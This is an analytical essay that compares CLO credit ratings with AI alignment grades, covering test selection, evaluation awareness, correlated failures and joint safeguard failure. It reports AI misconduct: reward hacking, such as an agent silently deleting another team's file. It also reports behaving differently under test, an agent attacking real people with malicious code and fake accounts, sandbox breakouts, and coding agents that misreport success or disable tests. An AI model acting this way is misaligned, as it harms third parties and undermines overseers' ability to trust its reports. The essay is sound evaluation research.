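If 0.12 is right, the tranche's rating is justified only if recoveries are high enough. Its risk is well below Fitch's AAA limit of 0.19% when lenders recover 57.5% of defaulted loans, but about seven times that limit when they recover 40%. Recoveries tend to be worse when many companies default at once, so the 40% column is more relevant in a severe recession.

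Nickerson and Griffin calculate that the lower correlations led the agencies to understate the credit risk of CLOs by 26%, a small error compared with those in the ratings of subprime bonds. *Model specification and collateralized debt obligation (mis)pricing* also suggests caution about how much frailty can explain. It compared models and found that better correlation assumptions would have produced fewer AAA-rated CDO securities, but that the correlation assumptions accounted for only a modest part of the overall pricing errors.

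### What happened in 2020?

Griffin and Nickerson (2020), in *Are CLO Collateral and Tranche Ratings Disconnected?*, followed 1,185 CLOs with $591 billion of debt through the first months of the pandemic. By the end of August, S&P had downgraded 30% of the loans it rated in these pools, and Moody's had downgraded 26%. Each had downgraded only about 2% of the tranches by value, and neither had downgraded any AAA tranche.

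Some gap was expected because junior tranches absorb losses first, but the agencies' own methods implied more downgrades of the top tranches. S&P compares two numbers for each tranche: the share of loans that might default in a crisis as severe as the rating is meant to withstand, and the largest share that could default without the tranche losing money. A tranche normally passes if the second number is higher. For some CLOs, the trustee, who administers the deal, reports both numbers for the AAA tranche every month.

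| Date and assumptions | AAA tranches that failed S&P's test |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | 2.05% |
| June 2020 | 12.5% |
| August 2020 | 8% |
| August, if managers had not moved into shorter loans | 12.5% |
| August, under S&P's criteria from before 2019 | 13.4% |
| August, if managers had not sold risky loans | 17.25% |

The last three rows are Griffin and Nickerson's estimates. Managers improved their results partly by replacing long loans with shorter ones, which are safer under S&P's model. This may not reduce the actual risk, because a manager who buys a three-year loan and then another one is exposed to company defaults for six years. Selling risky loans does make the remaining pool safer, but selling them at a low price leaves the CLO with a permanent loss.

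Moody's had published guidance on how ratings would change if the loans in a pool became riskier. Applied to the 2020 deterioration, that guidance implied downgrades for about 9% of Aaa tranches.

Griffin owns three research and consulting firms that investigate financial fraud, and both he and Nickerson consult on credit ratings through one of them. They therefore have a commercial interest in criticism of the agencies. The 8% figure, however, comes directly from the trustees' reports and does not depend on their modeling.

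A tranche that fails the AAA test may still be very safe. In a sample deal in S&P's primer, a AAA tranche has to survive defaults of 57.9%, and a AA+ tranche 52.7%. A tranche that could survive 55% would miss AAA by one notch. Griffin and Nickerson found that selling the loans at June 2020 prices would have repaid every AAA tranche in full. In 2021, S&P upgraded 265 US CLO tranches and downgraded 17, so its decision to leave the senior ratings in place turned out well. But Griffin and Nickerson found no announcement that S&P had switched to another method, so investors could not tell why a tranche that failed the published test had kept its rating.

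### Sound ratings or mild tests?

The record is strong evidence that CLO ratings had nothing like the faults of ABS CDO ratings. Most BB tranches issued before 2010 survived the financial crisis, even though they had far less protection than the AAA tranches. Pool losses must therefore have stayed well below the level at which AAA investors lose money.

For the same reason, the record is weak evidence on whether the AAA tranches meet a standard as strict as 0.19%. If the 1,540 older tranches had been independent, the absence of defaults would be good evidence that their default probability was no higher than about 0.19%. But they all depended on the same economy, and CLOs hold many of the same loans. According to S&P's primer, 250 companies account for about half of all the assets in US CLOs. A typical AAA tranche lasts around seven years, so in the extreme case where the tranches either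 all fail or all survive, 30 years of ratings amount to only about four separate trials. Even if the true failure probability were 1.3%, as in the worst case in the correlation table, four trials would have a 95% chance of producing no failures.

The LSTA, the loan industry's trade association, rejects the idea that the record is a fluke. It cites Bank of America research that found no default rate could cause losses on AAA tranches if recoveries matched their historical average. If the AAA tranche is 64% of the pool and every loan repays at least 64%, the tranche takes no loss even if every company defaults. But S&P's expected recovery of 57.5% is below 64%.

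S&P's October 2024 stress tests assume conditions worse than any downturn in its CLO record, and they show the risks of default and downgrade separately. The results below assume a 30% recovery on defaulted loans.

| Loans that default | Loans rated CCC | AAA tranches that stay AAA | AAA tranches that stay at BBB− or higher | BBB tranches that stay at BBB− or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 93% | 100% | 45% |
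| 10% | 20% | 52% | 100% | 7% |
| 15% | 30% | 19% | 100% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 40% | 10% | 99.7% | 0.1% |

In the harshest case, nine out of ten AAA tranches would lose that rating, though almost none would fall to junk. An investor whose rules require AAA could then be in trouble without losing any principal.

A long period with few defaults can also lead a rating agency to loosen its standards. According to GlobalCapital's *S&P to ease CLO and CDO ratings methodology*, S&P announced plans to recalibrate its CLO tools because its models had predicted more defaults than had occurred. Recalibrating is reasonable if the models were too strict. But high correlation between defaults also produces few defaults in most periods, so S&P could mistakenly allow larger AAA tranches based on the same data.

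The next common shock may come from software companies, which made up 10.8% of US CLO assets in 2025, more than any other industry. S&P Global's *Inside U.S. CLO Markets* (2026) lists AI's disruption of the software industry as a growing concern. Octus (2026), a credit data firm, found that 11 CLOs had failed a test of whether their loans still covered their debts. Most of the failures came during a sell-off of software loans in February, and all were at the two lowest rated levels of debt.

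S&P already checks whether AAA and AA tranches could survive the default of every company in the pool's largest industry, with a recovery of only 17%. If every software company defaulted with that recovery, a typical pool would lose 9%. In the sample deal, this would wipe out the unrated bottom tranche and about a quarter of the BB tranche. If every IT services company defaulted as well, the loss would rise to 12.9%, wiping out the rest of the BB tranche and about a sixth of the BBB tranche. That is far below the 36% at which AAA investors begin to lose money.

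## What does an alignment grade assume about its test cases?

An alignment grade is a score, rank or risk level meant to show how safely an AI system behaves or how well it follows its intended aims. The grade depends on which test cases people choose in advance. S&P's analysts also choose their cases, and they can test a CLO against the default of every software company because they thought of that case. This comparison is an inference from how people construct the two kinds of grade. What happened to mortgage bonds is not evidence about the behavior of any AI model.

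### Failure rates and risk levels

Some alignment grades are failure rates. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a benchmark that tests agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own, for reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant of a scenario runs five times. One agent, asked to free up space in storage that several teams shared, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

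The grade is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan graded 20 models this way. The table shows eight of them, and some of its figures come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
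| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Anthropic also grades its own models in words. For each model, it publishes a system card that describes the model and its tests, and it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is behavior the developer did not intend.

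| 2026 | Model | Alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the company moved from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

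Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* bases the level on eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Another is that undiscovered misalignment limited to particular contexts would cause little expected harm. Anthropic lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, may be "more prevalent than we believe".

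The last step is a judgment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls decisions about such risk categories "a function of vibes", but tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 remains low. Outside checks have been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August argument on behalf of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. S&P's mortgage analysts had likewise relied on the issuers' own loan data.

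### When does a test result carry over to use?

A failure rate from tests predicts the failure rate in use only if the test cases resemble the cases that come up in use. Even if the tests cover every kind of case, the proportions can differ. Gray Swan gives its 25 scenarios equal weight, so a model could score 0.8% by cheating in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. That model would cheat in 10% of runs at a company that used it for that kind of task half the time, and in none at a company that had no such tasks.

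Use also brings cases that have no counterpart in the tests. Let *r* be the measured failure rate, *q* the share of cases in use that are unfamiliar in this sense, and *f* the failure rate on those cases. Then:

> failure rate in use = (1 − *q*) · *r* + *q* · *f*

Suppose a model fails in 0.01% of tests, 1% of the cases in use are unfamiliar, and the model fails in 10% of those:

> 0.99 × 0.01% + 1% × 10% = 0.0099% + 0.1% = 0.11%

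The failure rate in use is eleven times the rate given by the grade, although the tests measured the familiar cases correctly. About nine in ten failures come from the 1% of cases that are unfamiliar.

The next table keeps *q* at 1% and *f* at 10% and changes only the measured rate.

| Measured failure rate | Failure rate in use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 2 |
| 0.8% | 0.89% | 1.1 |
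| 8% | 8.02% | 1.0 |

The best grades are the least reliable, because a few unfamiliar cases can push the true rate well above a very small measured one. Gray Swan's ranking is much more reliable than such a grade would be. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in every unfamiliar case and Gemini 3.8 Flash in none, unfamiliar cases would have to make up 38% of use before Astra cheated as often as Flash. S&P's grades of subprime bonds were also more reliable as a ranking than as estimates of default rates.

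Analysts could estimate *r* from loan records, but those records came from years of rising house prices and held very little evidence about *f*. Suppose *r* is S&P's 0.488% default rate for BBB bonds and *q* is one bank's 5% chance of a housing meltdown. If almost all BBB bonds failed in a meltdown, the formula would give 0.95 × 0.488% + 5%, or about 5.5%, which is also eleven times the assumed rate.

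More tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem. A tester needs about 30,000 independent runs without a failure to be 95% confident that *r* is below 0.01%, but those runs provide no information about *f*. If the tester instead drew 30,000 cases at random from actual use, about 300 would be unfamiliar and the model would fail in about 30 of them.

The measured failure rate can also be too low on the familiar cases, because testers miss some failures. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to find cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. The US standards agency NIST warns that its cheating figures show what its tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

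Most people who consult a cheating rate want to know about tasks more important than the ones in the test. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about "settings where the stakes are higher". InternetUA's report mentions Anthropic research from August that gives this view some support, since models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. That is a reason to take a bad result seriously, but it doesn't show that a model with a good result on low-stakes tasks will behave well when more is at stake.

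### Do models behave differently under test?

If a model recognizes tests, every case in real use could be unfamiliar in one respect, because it is not a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's pre-release tests, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less of this text once they learned that a monitor was watching, which is not misconduct but shows that observation can change what a model does.

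A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes its grade less valid only if the suspicion changes how it behaves. Anthropic tried to measure this effect in its audit of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the awareness was connected to a concrete choice by the model.

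In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post's objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed behavior, or in which direction. That omission is serious, since a model that suspects a test might behave better to pass it, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

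A simple calculation shows how much the first possibility could hide. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, behaves normally in the other test runs, and never suspects a test in real use. If it is suspicious in a share *a* of the test runs, then:

> failure rate in use = measured failure rate / (1 − *a*)

The failure rate in use is 1.75 times the measured rate when *a* is 43%, and 25 times when *a* is 96%. If the model suspects every test, the measured rate is zero regardless of the failure rate in use. The factor of 25 is probably too pessimistic for Mythos 5.2, because a model can consider that a situation might be a test without changing its behavior. But the runs that arouse no suspicion may be the mildest ones, with little temptation to misbehave, in which case even 25 could be too low.

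Researchers can also suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic searched a model's internal activity for test awareness that the model had not put into words, then studied the effect of suppressing it. If bad behavior increases when researchers suppress this awareness, the rate measured in ordinary tests was too low. However, suppressing one internal state may disturb others.

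Different instructions can produce very different results on the same tasks. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no instruction against cheating, the cheating rate was 33.0%. With the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, it was 8.5%. Four models cheated more when told not to. A tester could honestly have reported either rate, and neither would apply to a user who writes different instructions.

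### Telling a model that the target is real

In July 2026 AISI discovered that its test of cyberattack skills had affected people outside the test. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, giving them access to the open internet and switching off some safety filters. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, so only one was among the other 79. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

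The rate of 9 in 43, or 21%, is not an estimate for ordinary use, where models have safeguards and seldom receive hacking challenges. Assuming that a rate carries over can therefore exaggerate a danger as well as hide one. Still, the type of failure in this incident had not led Anthropic to rate the risk above "very low" in June.

Mythos 5 justified its attacks in its reasoning by saying that the people it targeted were part of the simulation. If that belief caused the attacks, the model might behave well whenever it knew that people were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated copies of the original challenge and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real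 people. Models from other developers showed similar patterns, though less strongly.

In the same replay, AISI (2026) found that telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. This counts against the idea that the model behaved badly only because the test was unrealistic. The evidence is not conclusive, because the replay was also a simulation and the model may not have believed what it read. Its answers to direct questions make disbelief less likely, but a model may reason differently when answering a question than in the middle of a long task.

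Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is good advice about failures, but it doesn't cover how much credit to give for a pass when the model suspects a simulation.

In the replay, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often stated that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Attack rates alone can't establish which explanation is right when both training and awareness change from one model to the next.

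Another test allows a rough check. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a model can reach. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Suppose training had changed nothing and an unsuspecting Mythos 5.2 would still do this 39% of the time. To bring the measured rate down to 3.1%, awareness would have had to prevent the behavior in 92% of the scenarios where it would otherwise have occurred:

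> 1 − 3.1 / 39 = 92%

This is more than twice the 43% of audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice, so better training probably explains part of the fall. But awareness could still account for much of it, because the audit used different scenarios and suspicion can be nearly universal in some tests (96% in AISI's figure).

### Where the comparison with bonds fails

Once testers have imagined or encountered a dangerous case, they can repeat it as often as they like and measure *f*. AISI was able to recreate the conditions of its incident, change what the model knew about the target, and count the attacks again. It published the results less than three months after discovering the incident. S&P had no comparable way to test how BBB bonds would perform in a national fall in house prices.

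They can also pay other people to look for such cases. Since September 2024, Gray Swan has run 19 public competitions, with more than $1 million in prizes, in which participants try to make models break their rules. Participants have had 8.5 million conversations with 147 models. Most of what they find involves users deliberately manipulating models, which is only one source of failure. Still, a mortgage analyst had no comparable way to search for events outside the historical record.

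Developers can then train a model on the cases that testers find. This makes the model safer if the training generalizes, but if the model learns to handle only those cases, its grade improves more than its behavior in use. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they do not enter training data, which makes them harder to exploit than S&P's public CDO Evaluator was. But a company that wants to use a model cannot compare the private items with its own tasks, so it has little basis for estimating *q*.

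The other difference makes AI models harder to test than mortgage bonds. An AI model may recognize a test and perform better because of it, which a bond could not do. If so, adding more cases helps only if the model does not recognize them as tests, and a more capable model may recognize more of them.

One way around this problem is to study what models do in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. About 2% contained a severe case of misreporting success, and about 2% a severe case of evading oversight. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. Others reasoned that they should not disable a test and then disabled it anyway.

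Using these rates requires no assumption about how test results carry over to coding work, at least for the models and users in the sample. But 8,600 sessions are too few to reveal rare failures reliably. A catastrophic failure that occurred in 0.01% of sessions would have a 42% chance of not appearing in a sample of that size. Failures are also recorded only if someone notices them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

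## Can failures of AI systems be treated as independent?

A sample of 30,000 test runs supports a precise estimate only if the runs are independent. Testers often write many variants of one idea, and a model that fails on one variant is likely to fail on others. Correlation also matters when AI models check each other's work, or when a developer relies on two safeguards because it thinks both are unlikely to fail at once.

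### How much is a large test worth?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied a standard correction from the social sciences to tests of language models. One test, DROP, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong. Correcting for this made the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an average score, 3.05 times as large. The standard error became 1.88 times as large for MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, but only 1.10 times as large for the reading test RACE-H.

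Effective sample size expresses the same correction as a number of independent cases. For *n* cases in equal groups of *m*:

> effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two cases in the same group, so it corresponds to a default correlation, not an asset correlation. Moody's diversity score used the same formula but treated the whole pool as one group.

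Suppose a tester runs 2,000 prompts in 25 groups of 80, the correlation within each group is 0.3, and no failures occur:

> 2,000 / (1 + 79 × 0.3) = 2,000 / 24.7 = 81

The prompts carry about as much information as 81 independent ones. After *n* independent cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. The bound therefore rises from 0.15% to about 3.7%.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for tests of accuracy, since Miller's result for MGSM implies 0.28. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, questions based on the same rule had a much higher correlation, about 0.9. The effective sample size was about 130, one-fortieth of the number of questions, and the test could not reliably rank three leading models whose scores were within a point of each other.

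The 3.7% bound is an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calls this use of effective sample size a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group of prompts has its own failure rate. The last column below shows the results of applying that model to the example.

| Correlation within groups | Effective sample size | Rough upper bound | Beta-binomial upper bound |
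|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 225 | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 81 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 25 | 12% | 11% |

The rough bound is too high in the middle rows because the effective sample size matches the variance of the results but not the chance of seeing no failures. Moody's diversity score had a similar weakness with extreme losses. Even the better bound, at a correlation of 0.3, is nine times the bound for independent prompts.

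A tester who sees no failures cannot estimate *ρ* from that test and has to assume a value, as the rating agencies did for mortgage bonds. Using the correlation between average scores can be misleading. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) measured a model's scores on 11,873 reading questions and found almost no correlation between questions about the same paragraph, but a correlation of 0.064 in whether a score was among the highest 10%. In groups of 80, that would cut the effective sample size by a factor of six.

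Repeating the same case adds even less information than writing a variant of it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an answer by the same model gave only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Models can share errors because developers trained them on much of the same text, built them on the same base model, or trained one on another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both answered a question incorrectly, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

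| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement on errors was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. Agreement was also higher among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

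Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models appear to share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for such mistakes in a study of 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65 by measures that limit the effect of extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them made little difference. Unlike Kim and colleagues, this study found no clear sign that models from the same family were more alike.

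Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy, since two very accurate models agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated:

> similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. The measure has the same form as the formula for default correlation. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same band from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, but the study covered only multiple-choice questions and could not establish the cause.

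These shared mistakes matter for alignment grades because developers often use one model as a judge to grade another. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to mark it as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine judges, which were not shown the correct answers, grade answers from 39 models. One judge from the Qwen family scored a smaller Qwen model at 71% and a Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

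The same bias could distort a safety grade. Suppose two models each misbehave in 5% of test cases, but only one of them is similar to the judge. If the judge misses 10% of the unrelated model's failures and 50% of the similar model's, the measured failure rates would be 4.5% and 2.5%, and the similar model would look almost twice as safe.

A panel of judges is a partial solution. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with reference labels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on identifying the logical relationship between sentences. Both papers used the effective sample size formula to convert the average correlation between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges.

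| Panel | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five small public models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: the six leading models and five small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Kohli: nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |

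GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They were also right 91–93% of the time, and their majority vote was more accurate than that of the mixed panel in the fourth row (93.3% against 91.5%), so a panel of less correlated judges can still produce a worse verdict.

In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the 51 may be reasonable disagreements. But the panel still did no better than its best member.

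Redundancy can help even when errors are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defense program, and their programs often failed on the same inputs. The new study used AI agents instead, and 48 of their programs passed an initial screening. On a million test inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which would also explain why the human-written programs often failed on the same inputs.

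### What if two safeguards share a weakness?

If harm occurs only when two safeguards both fail, its probability behaves like the probability of a loss on the senior claim in the two-bond example. Suppose each safeguard misses 2% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, both miss the same action 2% × 2% = 0.04% of the time.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the protection systems of the Large Hadron Collider, warns against this multiplication when one event can defeat both barriers. If *c* is the probability of such an event, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the safeguards' failure rates when it does not occur, then:

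> both fail = *c* + (1 − *c*) · *q*₁ · *q*₂

Engineers often state the common cause as a beta factor, the share of each component's failures that also disable the others. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), typical values are 1–10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher for components that share a design, environment or maintenance. With a beta factor of 10%, *c* is 0.2% and each safeguard fails 1.8% of the time for other reasons:

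> 0.2% + 99.8% × 1.8% × 1.8% = 0.23%

That is almost six times the result for independent safeguards, although each safeguard still misses 2% of dangerous actions.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.23% |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 2.0% |

The engineering range may be too optimistic for two AI models. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that two AI judges each missed 10.5% of harmful actions, and that 5.2% were missed by both. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed 1.1%. The failures of a rule-based filter and an AI judge were close to independent. Adding a different kind of safeguard may therefore help more than adding another model, if that safeguard also works well on its own.

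The same question applies to the training methods meant to make models safe. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten methods that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion, but if they are perfectly correlated, it is still 10%. Dung and Mai then compared seven real methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three methods that need few extra resources to use with current models, including training on human feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven could fail if a model generalized from its safety training in a dangerous way. The analysis, which they call exploratory, identifies where methods might fail together but doesn't estimate how often they would. Adding up the benefits of methods with the same weakness would count protection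 twice, much as CDO ratings double-counted diversification.

### Can a team be less safe than one agent?

In the safeguard formula, a second safeguard at worst adds nothing, but a team of AI agents can do worse than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model. In one task, a single agent or a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers) built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

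The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each model about 30 times in each arrangement. Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs built by the same model alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to build a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A single agent's safety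 grade is therefore weak evidence of how safe a team will be, and a team's result on one task may not predict its result on another.

The main explanation for the sepsis result was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program and were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In the news task, the same behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model.

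Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change any part of the program. All five models were from Anthropic, and both tasks forced a conflict between safety and another goal, so the gaps may differ for other models or for tasks without such a conflict.

### Correlation without tranches

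An alignment grade that is an average failure rate has no tranches, so it has no thin slice that a small error can wipe out. Correlation between failures leaves the expected average unchanged, as it does for a pool of bonds, but it makes the estimate less certain and changes who the failures affect.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring to show how correlated failures can affect people. Each firm used an AI model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for every job, but an applicant whom one model underrated was also likely to be ranked low by the others.

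Shared failures are also much easier to measure in AI models than they were in mortgage bonds, because testers can give several models the same cases and count how often they fail together. But measuring rare joint failures still requires large tests. If one in 10,000 dangerous actions gets past both of two safeguards, a tester would expect only three joint misses in 30,000 independent cases. The count also applies only to the kinds of cases tested.

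### What could developers report with a grade?

The easiest addition would be for testers to report the number of groups of related cases and the effective sample size. They already have the data, and *evalci* (2026) is free software for the calculations. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials, and none with information about correlation. However, testers must decide which cases are related and, if they see no failures, assume a correlation, so they could choose a low value to make the result look better.

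Publishing the result under several assumptions would limit that freedom. Moody's began doing something similar for its structured-finance ratings after the crisis. The extra calculation takes little work, but a buyer who wants one number may find a range hard to use. In the example of 2,000 prompts, the upper bound runs from 0.15% to 11%, and that range reflects the evidence more accurately than 0.15% alone.

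Describing the evaluation distribution would take more work, because developers would have to compare their tests with records of real use, which may contain private conversations. Kaur compared two public safety tests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were at least three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But Kaur also points out that ordinary queries are a poor guide to deliberate attacks. Publishing the test cases would also let developers train models to pass them. Listing only the kinds of cases and their proportions would reveal less.

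The most useful figure for combined safeguards is the joint failure rate, or how often they all fail on the same case. To measure it, a developer must run every safeguard on every case, even if the first would have blocked the action. Goel and colleagues want developers to publish each model's result on each test item so that others can calculate how errors overlap. If the test items are dangerous actions, attackers could use these results to find the ones that get past every safeguard. To prevent this, an independent body could hold the cases and publish only the joint rates.

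Kaur also recommends reporting how often a test finds a fault in a model known to have it. If the test finds the fault only half the time, a pass is weak evidence of safety. Someone must first build or find a model with the fault, and a planted fault may be easier to detect than one that arose by accident. A model that recognizes the test could also hide a fault that the test finds in the model known to have it.
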